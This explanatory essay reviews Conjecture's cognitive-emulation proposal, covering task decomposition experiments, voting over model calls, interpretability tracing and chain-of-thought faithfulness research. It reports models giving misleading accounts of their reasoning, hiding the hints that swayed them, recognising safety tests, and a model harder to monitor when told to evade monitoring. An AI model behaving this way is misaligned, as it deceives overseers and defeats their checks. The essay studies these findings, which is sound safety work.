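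In the relay, programmers worked on puzzles in the style of Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing a short program. Each person had about ten minutes, wrote notes in a shared document and handed it to the next person. In the discussion of *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020), one participant recalled a puzzle about prime numbers that needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime. Somebody could write that test in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle.

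Another participant gave a more negative account, which a critic of decomposition later passed on. People spent most of their turn trying to understand the notes, and they kept repeating one another's work. Eventually someone, usually the same person, ignored the document and solved the whole puzzle alone. The two accounts are compatible because programmers have known for decades that a prime test is a useful separate piece, so nobody in the relay had to discover it.

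Ten minutes is also a harsh limit. One researcher sympathetic to the idea predicted before anyone played that a hard puzzle would take more than 50 times as long by relay, because explaining a half-finished solution takes up most of a turn. He said he would have been much more hopeful about 30-minute turns. So the relay mostly measured the time lost in handing work over, and a computer program that passes on a complete record loses less time this way than a person reading notes.

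By October 2019, Ought had switched from having people do a task in pieces to having them check an expert's work in pieces. More than 60 participants were putting in over 150 hours a week between them. *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) summarises one experiment, which used short arguments about film reviews. Each participant judged one step of an argument without seeing the review or the other steps. Together they caught some false claims, because an argument for a false claim had to contain an implausible step. But they disagreed a lot about which steps were valid, and Ought concluded that the method was brittle even for arguments of one to five steps.

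That result is awkward for CoEm because its reviewers would have to judge steps in much longer chains. Ought expected better results from clearer guidelines, more kinds of evidence and larger trees. In a comment on Evans's post, Wei Dai later asked whether this was the final update, since the experiments didn't seem very conclusive and he could find nothing more recent. His description seems right, because the experiments were too small and constrained to refute the idea and provided little evidence for it.

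Ought had been testing language models alongside people since 2019, when the models correctly answered 30% of a set of questions that take several searches to answer. A large part of the models' appeal was that they could work at scale. A tree of 10,000 small questions would require a crowd of paid participants, while a model could answer them all in an afternoon. A supporter of the programme said that Ought had never expected a handful of people to solve very hard problems this way, and had planned early on to automate splitting up the problems or reuse earlier answers.

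### Decomposition with language models

Early language models benefited a great deal from working in steps. EleutherAI's *Factored Cognition* gives results for GPT-3 on nested arithmetic, in which the answer to one small sum goes into the next. Working step by step, GPT-3 solved 66% of the problems with one level of nesting, 39% with two and 17% with three. When it answered directly, it solved 15%, 4% and 2%. Step-by-step accuracy still fell by more than half between two levels and three.

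Ought then applied the idea to Elicit, its research assistant for people reading scientific papers. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, began each task with a simple program that made a few model calls. They ran it on papers for which they knew the right answers, looked for the step that had gone wrong, and then split that step further or rewrote its instructions. For example, a program that looks for the placebo in a drug trial might first choose the most relevant section of the paper and then read the answer from it. If it kept choosing the wrong section, a developer could have it list the experiments in the paper and ask about each one. The results on papers the developers had set aside for testing were:

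| Task | Simpler program | After repeated splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the placebo in a medical trial | 25% | 65% |
| Assess how well participants kept to a treatment | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about papers on language processing | 38% | 69% |

These are large gains on real work, and the programs are similar to what Conjecture later called tactics. The programs were still wrong about a third of the time, though, and their developers had the correct answers to compare with, which nobody has for an open research problem. Most of the improvement came from helping the model handle long documents, so the gains would probably be smaller with a model that already reads them well.

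A model can also get a question wrong after answering all of its subquestions correctly. Reppert and colleagues cite earlier research that put the rate of such failures, called the "compositionality gap", at about 40%. For example, a model might know who wrote a novel and where that writer was born, but still get the birthplace of the novel's author wrong when asked for it directly. Prompting the model to ask and answer follow-up questions narrowed the gap. In a CoEm, ordinary code or a person could often combine the answers, but combining them still has to be counted as a step that can fail.

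### How errors build up

If errors are independent and each step succeeds with probability *p*, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*^*n*. At 99% per step, the chance of success is 37% for 100 steps and 0.004% for 1,000.

Voting helps enormously. Suppose the system tries each step three times and takes the majority answer. If each try fails with probability *q*, the vote goes wrong when two or three tries fail, which has probability

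3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³.

For *q* = 1%, that is about 0.03%, so tripling the work makes each step more than 30 times as reliable. But the formula assumes that one try's failure has no bearing on the next, and copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, as in the example of the forged invoices. Suppose that in 0.2% of steps there is a shared fault of this kind:

| Method | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
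|---|---|---|
| One try per step | 37% | 0.004% |
| Majority of three independent tries | 97% | 74% |
| Majority of three, with a shared fault in 0.2% of steps | 79% | 10% |

More votes would barely improve the last figure, because the shared faults alone would limit it to about 13.5% even if voting removed every independent error. In the worked example about strokes, all three tries could use the figures for the whole trial, and voting would not catch the mistake.

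The calculation is too pessimistic for tasks in which later steps expose earlier mistakes. For example, a scientist who misreads a number may notice the error when the conclusion looks absurd. The calculation is about right for tasks in which each step builds on the last and nobody rechecks earlier steps.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed that, under good conditions, LLMs can use voting to complete a task of more than a million steps without an error. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *D* disks takes at least 2^*D* − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. In tests that other researchers published earlier in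 2025, leading models usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate soon dropped to zero as disks were added.

Meyerson and colleagues gave every move to a separate model call. Each call received the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returned the next move and the resulting position, which the system passed to the next call. No call received the long history of the game, so each input contained little that could cause errors.

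For each move, the system kept asking until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If a single try is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong tries agree with one another, which is the worst case, the vote picks the right answer with probability

*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*).

If the model makes one error in 1,000 tries at a step, requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes gives about a 35% chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right, and requiring a lead of three raises that to 99.9%. Each extra vote cuts the error rate per step by a factor of about 1,000, so a much longer task needs only a slightly larger lead. The cost would rise steeply if each call handled several moves, because two answers would count as the same vote only if every move matched.

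The system used a lead of three and GPT-4.1 mini, a cheap OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before answering. It completed the puzzle without error. Conjecture wanted to avoid depending on the most intelligent model available, and this result is good evidence that some long tasks can be done without it.

Even here, separate tries sometimes failed on the same move. Meyerson and colleagues expected the first two tries to both be wrong on at most one or two moves, but found considerably more such moves when they accepted every reply. One move took 18 rounds of voting, and they could not see why such moves were harder than the rest. They reduced the problem by discarding replies that were unusually long or badly formatted, since a model whose reasoning had gone wrong tended to produce long replies. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time. For harder cases,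 they suggest rewording the question between tries or using a variety of models.

The puzzle is an easy case for decomposition because its steps are known in advance. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy in every prompt, so no model had to think of one. Each move has one right answer, which let the researchers measure the error rate on a sample and choose the size of the lead before they began. The moves are also all alike, and a few lines of ordinary code could produce the whole solution. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and distinguish carrying out a plan from having the insight that produces it. They also report promising early tests on multiplying large numbers, in which some models proposed ways to split the problem and others voted on the proposals.

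Voting would be harmful on steps that a model usually gets wrong. If a single try is right 40% of the time and the wrong tries agree, accepting the first answer to lead by three votes gives the right answer only 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten gives it less than 2% of the time. Many important research decisions could be like this, because new ideas often look wrong to most people at first. If a model also tended to judge such an idea wrong, a majority vote among its copies would almost always reject it.

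### Who finds the steps?

An independent alignment researcher who had worked at several start-ups argued in 2022 that working life shows how bad people are at splitting up intellectual problems. Factories divide physical production very well, but a business owner who knows what he wants and a lawyer who knows contract law will usually draw up a worse contract than an owner who is also a lawyer. A product designer who can't write code and an engineer who doesn't understand the design have the same problem. Businesses have long had strong financial reasons to solve it, but they have no general solution.

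An engineer who agreed with him described hardware teams of about ten people who had to explain their work to one another constantly. Sometimes the best way to fix a problem with a laser was to change an algorithm. A problem with a chip might disappear once somebody realised the customer needed something slightly different. A manager who divided the project into laser, chip and software groups on the first day and kept them apart would have ruled out those solutions. The engineer believed that replacing the ten people with 100 who each spent a tenth of the time would have wrecked the project.

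The main objection to relying on decomposition is that splitting a problem well requires knowing which parts affect which, and on a new problem that may be most of what there is to discover. Choosing the steps would then require the insight that builders hoped to do without. A critic who raised this objection added that a safety plan built on decomposition works only if nearly every part of alignment research can be split cleanly, since one part that can't could be enough to stop the work.

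Defenders replied that companies with hundreds of employees achieve things that individuals can't. He agreed, but said the question is whether a group can succeed when nobody in it does a large share of the thinking. Another reader pointed out that economists explain much of the waste in organisations by conflicts of interest, and copies of one AI would have none. But people who want the same thing still have trouble coordinating. During the pandemic, one group of housemates who trusted one another spent hours each week negotiating what each could safely do, because it was hard to find out how much an activity mattered to one person and how much risk it posed to the others. They stopped only when they put a price on the risk of infection and let everyone decide for themselves.

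A better reply is that copies of a model can share a method of working with almost no effort. A company has to train every new employee, while a builder who spends a year designing a good procedure can give it to a million copies at once. The critic accepted this but said the procedure would then matter most, and supporters should be developing and testing it on people now.

Some of the evidence against decomposition doesn't carry over to CoEm. Ought's participants had a few minutes and saw only a fragment of the task, but a step in a CoEm could be as large as a reviewer can follow and could come with the full record of earlier steps. But larger steps leave more of the work inside an opaque model. Builders could also let a model propose the steps and have people approve them. This suits mathematics, where checking that three lemmas together imply a theorem is often much easier than thinking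 of the lemmas. It works less well for a research plan, because a reviewer may be unable to tell that the plan omits the crucial question.

The invention of logical induction, MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, shows both the value and the limits of splitting up a problem. Its main inventor began with a list of properties that a good method should have, then found systems with one of them, then several, and finally all of them. Splitting the problem this way clearly helped him search. But the finished method has no parts that correspond to the separate properties, so nobody could have built it by solving each one and joining the results. A CoEm could have helped him test candidates, but it is much less clear that any series of small steps would have contained the final idea.

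### When every part makes sense and the whole doesn't

Even if builders find good steps and make each one reliable, they may not understand what the whole system is doing. A reader of the February post had warned that dividing an AI into components doesn't by itself make it interpretable, and the critic of decomposition made the same point about computer hardware. He understands how a transistor works, how transistors form a processor, and how to write and train a neural network that runs on it, but he doesn't understand what the trained network is doing. Similarly, someone who watched every logic gate in a computer could confirm that each one behaves properly and still learn almost nothing about whether the program is stealing passwords.

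Readable steps can produce the same problem on a small scale. In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs raised the price of a biology textbook on Amazon above $23 million. One program set its price at 99.8% of the other seller's, and the other set its price at about 127% of the first seller's, so each round raised both prices by roughly 27%. Each rule fits on one line and looks harmless by itself. Readable parts have a real advantage here, because anyone who saw both rules could explain the result within minutes, but someone had to look at them together first.

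Large trees of model calls could go wrong in ways that are harder to spot. If a step low in the tree returns a false but alarming message, the step above must either pass it on or drop it. Messages that sound urgent or convincing will tend to travel further than dull, accurate ones, even if every step is honest and aimed at helping. Checking the steps individually might not reveal this, because passing on an apparently urgent warning is usually sensible. Regular experiments would help by stopping false claims before they travelled far.

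Meyerson and colleagues are more optimistic about safety. They argue that small steps let people restrict what each model sees and does, make it harder for models to collude against their users, and allow builders to use weaker models. These are good reasons to expect less trouble from any single call, but they are much less useful for predicting what a million calls will do together on a task whose right answer nobody knows.

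Supporters of decomposition accept that understandable parts don't guarantee an understandable whole. They reply that engineers can choose to combine parts in understandable ways, and already do so in very complicated machines. Leahy made a similar argument, using his laptop as an example. One supporter considered the problem more a matter of engineering than of research.

The comparison is fair, but engineers deliberately keep the connections between a laptop's parts narrow. A transistor passes on a high or low voltage, whereas one tactic may pass another a page of English, which leaves more room for error. For example, a customer and a builder may agree on the meaning of every word in a conversation, and the customer can still end up with the wrong kitchen. Conjecture's programs can make the whole system easier to predict by restricting a model's output to a number or a choice between two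 options, but an open-ended research task needs richer messages.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which a reader suggested in this debate, is a method safety engineers use to examine whole systems. It treats a system as a set of controllers that act on something and receive feedback about it. Analysts consider how each controller could cause harm even if every part worked as designed. In the program for checking medical claims, the reviewer who approves the verdict is a controller, and her feedback is a record that leaves out any table the model ignored. Someone who inspected the eight steps one at a time could easily miss this gap, because it lies in what one step passes to another.

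## Do readable steps show what the system is really doing?

In the program for checking medical claims, language models carry out three of the eight steps. A safety analyst could map everything that passes between the steps and still not know how the model in step 4 chooses a table. Conjecture would call it a leak if the model took whichever table came first, even though the builders had labelled the step "find the results for the patients in the claim" and the model gave a sensible reason for its choice.

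Researchers have looked for mismatches between a model's explanation and its internal computation by tracing the computation and comparing the two. They have also planted cues that change a model's answer and checked whether its written reasoning mentions them.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

One of the clearest examples is a simple sum. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. They found two calculations running in parallel:

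- One estimates the size of the answer. Parts of the network respond to a number near 36 and a number near 60, and they activate a part that represents "the sum is near 92".
- The other finds the last digit. Parts that respond to a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate an entry in a kind of lookup table, which leads to "the sum ends in 5".

The network then combines the results. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is correct.

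The researchers also asked Claude for the sum and then asked it to explain briefly how it got the answer. Claude wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. When they traced the answer in this exchange, they found the same parallel calculations as before.

They think Claude learned the two skills separately. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and it learned to do them through whatever circuits gradient descent built. Nisbett and Wilson found that people also describe plausible methods that they didn't use. Many people know the one-digit sums by heart, but they don't usually combine them with a rough estimate of the total, as Claude does. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, describes a model that adds in an even stranger way. To add 6 and 8, it works out in parallel what remainder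 the sum leaves when divided by each of several numbers, including 2, 5 and 10. Together, the remainders represent the answer.

Claude's answer to this sum is exactly what human reasoning would have produced, but its unusual method would lead to different mistakes. Someone who adds by carrying may forget the 1 and get 85, which can't happen with 32 + 54 because there is nothing to carry. If Claude's rough estimate were off by more than 5, it would pick the wrong number with the right last digit, such as 96 instead of 86, whether or not the sum involved a carry. Claude rarely gets sums this small wrong, but a builder who believed its explanation would look for errors in the wrong places.

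### How the tracing works, and where it fails

A single neuron in a language model usually responds to several unrelated things, so researchers learn little by looking at neurons one at a time. Lindsey and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They trained a replacement model to imitate part of the original. Its units, called features, are rarely active and often correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or "ends in 9". The replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.
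2. They ran a prompt and calculated how strongly each active feature raised or lowered the others and the final answer. They drew this as a graph, removed the minor connections and grouped similar features by hand.
3. They went back to the original model, suppressed or swapped some of the features, and checked whether its output changed as the graph predicted.

The last step matters most, because the graph describes the replacement model and is only a hypothesis about the original model. In one such test, Claude predicted the year in an academic citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. It correctly predicted 1995 by adding 36 to 1959, using the same lookup entry for 6 and 9. When the researchers swapped that entry for the one for 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998. This showed that the entry does arithmetic in the original model, even when nobody has asked for a sum. An engineer who altered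 it to correct a fault in Claude's addition might also change the dates in its citations.

The same tool can sometimes distinguish real reasoning from an invented account. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64, the trace showed it working from the square root of 64, matching its written steps. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, it claimed to have used a calculator that it didn't have, and the trace showed no sign of a calculation. In another version, the user said he had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so Claude worked backwards from 4 and reported a cosine of 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's answer, Claude's derivation changed to match. In the square root problem, Claude reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

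Lindsey and colleagues report that tracing gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their published examples from these successes. Even in those cases, the graphs covered only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The replacement model doesn't reproduce the original exactly, and the researchers fill the gap with "error" terms that nobody can interpret. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given. These patterns determine which earlier words the model draws on, so the graph can't explain why it drew on one part of the text rather than another, which a reviewer would want to know for step 4 of the medical program.

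### Planting hints

Models now usually write out a "chain of thought", a series of steps in ordinary language, before they answer. The chain is faithful if it matches the computation that produced the answer. Tracing that computation takes a lot of work even for a single answer, so most researchers test the written reasoning without looking inside the model.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) breaks this into four requirements. Each step must make a difference to the answer, the answer must depend on the steps, the steps must include every important cause, and the reasoning must be sound. Suppose a model is finding the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 cm and 12 cm. It might miscalculate the long side as 16 cm, use the correct 13 cm in the next line without comment, and answer 30 cm. Following the written steps would give 33 cm, so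 the model must have got the 13 some other way.

Soundness doesn't belong with the other three conditions, at least for cognitive emulation. A model that reasons badly but describes that reasoning accurately has given a faithful account, and a CoEm is supposed to make some human mistakes. Barez and colleagues concede that soundness isn't strictly required, but then list it as necessary.

In an early test published in 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always the same letter. On new questions, the models often chose that letter even when it was wrong. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern.

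Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this more systematically in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They studied reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that the user favours a certain answer, or information the model shouldn't have had. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint.

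In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 models with publicly available weights on 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 of the 35,856 runs that included one.

| Test | Model | Hints acknowledged, among those that changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
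| Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Young, lowest | Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% |
| Young, highest | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% |

Young found that a model's family and training predicted how often it acknowledged cues better than its size did. The variation between models suggests that low rates aren't inevitable, but a CoEm would need a higher rate than the best of them achieved. If hidden cues influenced ten steps of a workflow, and each step independently acknowledged its cue 89.9% of the time, the record would include all ten cues only 34% of the time.

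These percentages are less exact than they look. When Young applied three classification methods to the same cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that appealed to the user's opinion, some of the methods agreed with each other little more than they would by chance. Barez and colleagues also cite a warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. A hint might prompt a model to find an argument it would otherwise have missed, and that argument might then settle the answer. The written reasoning would then be accurate except for leaving out where the idea came from.

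Young also counted keywords and found that the models referred to the hint in about 87.5% of their private reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers. He concludes that models recognise the influence and suppress it. The counts don't establish this, since a model can mention a hint without recognising that it changed the answer, and final answers are shorter and leave out most of the reasoning. The counts do support saving the whole chain of thought, not only the result, when building a workflow out of model calls.

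Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions on standard benchmarks. For instance, a model may answer "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse, giving a different plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments is wrong, and the real cause may be a bias towards "yes". Models trained to reason at length did better in these tests but were still not entirely faithful.

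Many researchers still rely on written reasoning. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought. They estimated that 217 of the papers, including 14 of the 35 on medical AI, depended on the reasoning accurately describing the model's computation.

### Training that rewards only the answer

CoEm's prospects depend partly on how developers train the models it would use. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher associated with MIRI, discussed this in *o1 is a bad idea*, which links to Conjecture's original post. He published it in November 2024, soon after OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model.

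Demski thought that earlier language models were more or less doing what they appeared to be doing, and that this was valuable. A model that appeared to be helping with a tax return was, in a loose sense, trying to help. He considered this a weak kind of interpretability, but enough to make approaches like cognitive emulation worth trying, because these models had brought informal human concepts into a computer without anyone having to define them. If GPT-4's answers improved when it reasoned step by step, the meaning of the steps was probably responsible, since nobody had trained it to write steps for any other effect.

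Training for o1 changed this. If *z* is the written reasoning, *y* the final answer and *R* the reward, then training that rewards only outcomes adjusts the model to increase

average of *R*(*y*) over many attempts at *z* and *y*.

The reward doesn't depend directly on the reasoning *z*, so two chains of thought that lead to equally good answers get the same reward, even if people can follow only one of them. A model can raise its reward by reasoning soundly, but Demski pointed out that it could also learn subtle ways of prompting itself and, in principle, a private language.

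Chen and colleagues found some support for this worry. They trained models in settings where using a hint earned a high reward, and the models learned to use the hints. As Young reports, the models mentioned using them less than 2% of the time. When Chen and colleagues used similar training on ordinary problems, faithfulness improved modestly and then levelled off.

The comparison with older models is less favourable to Demski. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that GPT-3.5's written steps could leave out what was driving its answers, so the property he wanted to preserve was already weak. Later studies found that reasoning models acknowledge hints more often than models without reasoning training. His fear of a private language is harder to assess with these tests, because they measure whether a model mentions an obvious cue in plain English. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt have shown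 that language models can hide information in text that reads normally, but that doesn't mean ordinary training leads them to do so.

One remedy readers suggested was process supervision, in which another model judges whether each step is correct, relevant and understandable. Demski replied that the resulting reasoning would look readable but could still contain patterns that only the model responds to. A better check would be to have a second model paraphrase the reasoning and see whether the answer stays the same. If the reasoning works because of its meaning, new wording shouldn't change the answer. The paraphrasing model would have to vary the wording enough to destroy any hidden pattern, without being manipulated by the text.

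One commenter ranked four ways of building AI:

1. A model with little reinforcement learning, inside a lot of hand-written structure.
2. A model trained to reason at length, with measures to keep its reasoning faithful.
3. The same without those measures, so that its reasoning drifts into jargon.
4. A model that reasons in its internal numbers and needn't write anything down.

He expected each step down the list to make systems less safe and more capable, and he expected companies to move down it anyway. Conjecture's design belongs at the top, and its builders would find it harder to stay there if the only capable models for sale came from further down.

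### Why people still read the reasoning

An unfaithful explanation can still be useful evidence, because it can omit parts of a model's reasoning and still sometimes reveal misbehavior. Researchers use "monitorability" to mean whether someone reading a model's reasoning can tell that the model is misbehaving or about to, which is a weaker requirement than faithfulness.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI Security Institute, argued for preserving people's ability to monitor a model's written reasoning. According to the summary in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), they argue that today's models reason in natural language, so people can check that reasoning for signs of bad intentions. Scott Emmons and colleagues added that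 a model needs its written steps on sufficiently hard tasks. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so in a long calculation it has to write intermediate results into the text and read them back.

This helps explain the poor results in the sum and hint tests. Claude can add 36 and 59 without writing anything, so its later explanation plays no part in the answer. Following a hint also takes hardly any reasoning. To plan a complicated fraud, a model would have to write down much more of its reasoning. But most steps in a CoEm would be small by design. A model can pick a table or judge a guess about an animal without writing down any reasoning, so the argument from necessity is weakest for the components Conjecture wanted to use.

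*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), by Mirtaheri and Belkin, reports an experiment that points the same way. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal values, to predict whether the model would use a planted hint. Probes applied before the model had written a word did as well as a language model that read the entire chain of thought, and probes applied after the reasoning did better still. The early result doesn't prove that the model had already decided, because a probe might detect that a question is hard and that hints tend to work on hard questions. But it does mean that people can sometimes learn as much from the internal values as from the written reasoning.

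Korbak and colleagues called the opportunity to monitor a model's reasoning fragile because a change in training or design could remove it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. The evidence came mostly from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI found no sign of hidden codes. OpenAI also reported that Astra behaved better overall, but concluded that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

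Astra reportedly used a looped transformer, which passes its internal values through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more computation before it writes anything. The experts Fortune (2026) interviewed feared that other companies would copy and extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all, though they didn't necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to follow. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

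### Does splitting the question help?

Conjecture's remedy was to divide the work into separate steps so that nobody has to rely on a model's account of them. In 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested a similar method, in which a model broke a question into subquestions, answered each in a separate context and then combined the answers. Young summarises the result as an improvement in faithfulness. The models in the study are now several generations old, and the effect may differ in size in models trained to reason at length.

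Answering subquestions in separate model calls could limit the influence of a user's opinion. Suppose a user writes, "I think the answer is C," above a question about a drug's side effects. The calls that answer the subquestions never receive that sentence, so it can't influence them directly. But the call that writes the subquestions does receive it, and might produce only subquestions about evidence that favours C. The call that combines the answers might also be biased towards C. Ordinary code could remove the user's opinion before either call, but only if a programmer had anticipated that kind of cue.

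To add 36 and 59, a program could send a model 6 + 9, store the 5 and carry the 1 in ordinary code, then send the model 3 + 5 + 1. The record of these steps would be accurate, because the code really does carry the 1. Within each call, the model would still look up a memorised sum, as most people do.

Faithful CoT, a method from Qing Lyu and colleagues, translates a question into a computer program, which ordinary software then runs to get the answer. The program shows how the answer is computed, but not how the system arrived at the translation. Young notes that the method doesn't extend to open-ended questions that nobody can express as a program.

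Splitting a task into steps can guarantee an accurate record of what passed from one step to the next, and it can keep some irrelevant information out of each step. A reviewer of the medical program would know for certain which numbers the model copied in step 4, but she would still have to ask the model why it copied them.

### Networks with most of the connections removed

If the opaque parts of a CoEm were readable, builders wouldn't need to trust anyone's explanation of them. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to train a readable network at OpenAI. In an ordinary language model, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron connects to many others. Gao and colleagues kept only the largest weights after each training step and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

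They trained these models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it when everything else was replaced with its average value. They required the circuit to reach an average penalty of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. Removing only the circuit badly damaged the model's performance, so the researchers had evidently found the parts that mattered for the task.

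One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of mark that opened it. An early layer contains one neuron that detects any opening quotation mark and another whose value is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later layer finds the opening mark using the first neuron, copies the value of the second, and outputs the matching mark. The whole mechanism has nine connections.

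This circuit is much closer to a component without leaks than anything in Claude, but it isn't one yet. Its main parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them to close quotations. Builders would have to account for the other 32 before they could say that these parts only close quotations. Gao and colleagues checked what the parts respond to across all the training data and found that some, but not all, have a single meaning.

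They also predicted a failure before they saw it. One model they studied detects whether one list of numbers is inside another by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. The researchers therefore expected the model to misjudge long lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

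Conjecture wanted this kind of foresight, and no test of the model's written explanations would have provided it. The example also shows that a system can be readable without emulating a person, though Conjecture wanted both. The researchers understand the bracket circuit well enough to know when it will fail, but the circuit takes an average, which a programmer matching brackets doesn't do.

Gao and colleagues describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". Making a model sparser at a fixed size made it easier to interpret but less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, whereas Centaur has 70 billion weights. Understanding each of the three circuits they examined closely also took about a day of a researcher's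 time, and those circuits were among the simplest.

Conjecture planned to use small, specialised modules, so it might have accepted weaker models. But matching quotation marks is a much simpler task than finding the right table in a medical paper. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) makes the approach look more promising. It examines two sparse models, a coding model of the type Gao and colleagues built and one trained on simple stories, and reports that people can interpret a substantial share of the surviving weights one at a time, far more than in an ordinary model. Gao and colleagues have also begun training sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with "bridges" that translate between the two, in the hope of explaining models that companies already use, but those results are preliminary.

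### Words the model hasn't written

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic described a way to read some of what a full-sized model is working on before it writes anything. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. At each token, a model holds a long list of numbers that its layers update one after another. The J-lens estimates which words would become more likely, now or later, if that list changed slightly at a given layer. If *h*ₗ is the list at layer *l* and *h*_final is the list at the last layer, the researchers calculate

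*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*ₗ

over 1,000 prompts and many positions in each. They multiply the current list by *J*ₗ, apply the model's usual procedure for turning its final list into scores for words, and look at the words with the highest scores. Because *J*ₗ is an average over many contexts, the lens picks out what the model is generally ready to put into words, including things it may never write in this particular answer.

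When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five, it wrote the numbers while the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done". When the model read faulty code, the lens showed that it had noticed the bug. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". The researchers call these representations the J-space and found that the model depends on them for harder reasoning. According to Anthropic's summary, when they blocked the J-space, Claude could still hold a normal conversation but lost its more advanced abilities.

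The J-space sometimes contained words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model was taking a safety test. When the researchers removed those representations, harmful tendencies that the test had missed could emerge. This is a serious problem for anyone who plans to test the parts of a CoEm one by one, because the tests will miss any harmful behaviour that a component shows only when it doesn't recognise a test.

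The J-lens could let builders compare a model's written reasons with what it was internally prepared to output. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) attempts this by tracking both through an answer. The two developed more similarly when the reasoning was faithful, especially towards the end. Such a detector has to learn from examples already labelled faithful or unfaithful, so mistakes in the labels would carry over into its classifications.

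A list of words also falls far short of describing a computation. The lens might show "Texas" while a model works out the capital of the state that contains Dallas, but it wouldn't show how the model got from Dallas to Texas or from Texas to Austin. It works only for concepts that fit into a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model's layers. The Anthropic researchers say that it captures the J-space only approximately, and that most of what the model does happens outside the J-space. A reviewer has good reason to stop the program if she sees "trick" on the list, but she learns much less from a list with nothing alarming on it.

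## Would a human-like system stay within human limits and still be useful enough?

Even if builders solved these problems and could say exactly how every component of a CoEm reached its answers, the system would still run on computers, which can run a program faster than a person thinks and run many copies of it at once. A reader of *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal* asked whether an AI that writes long texts in seconds, around the clock, is still within the range of human abilities. Conjecture's safety argument depends on systems staying within that range.

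### Speed and copies

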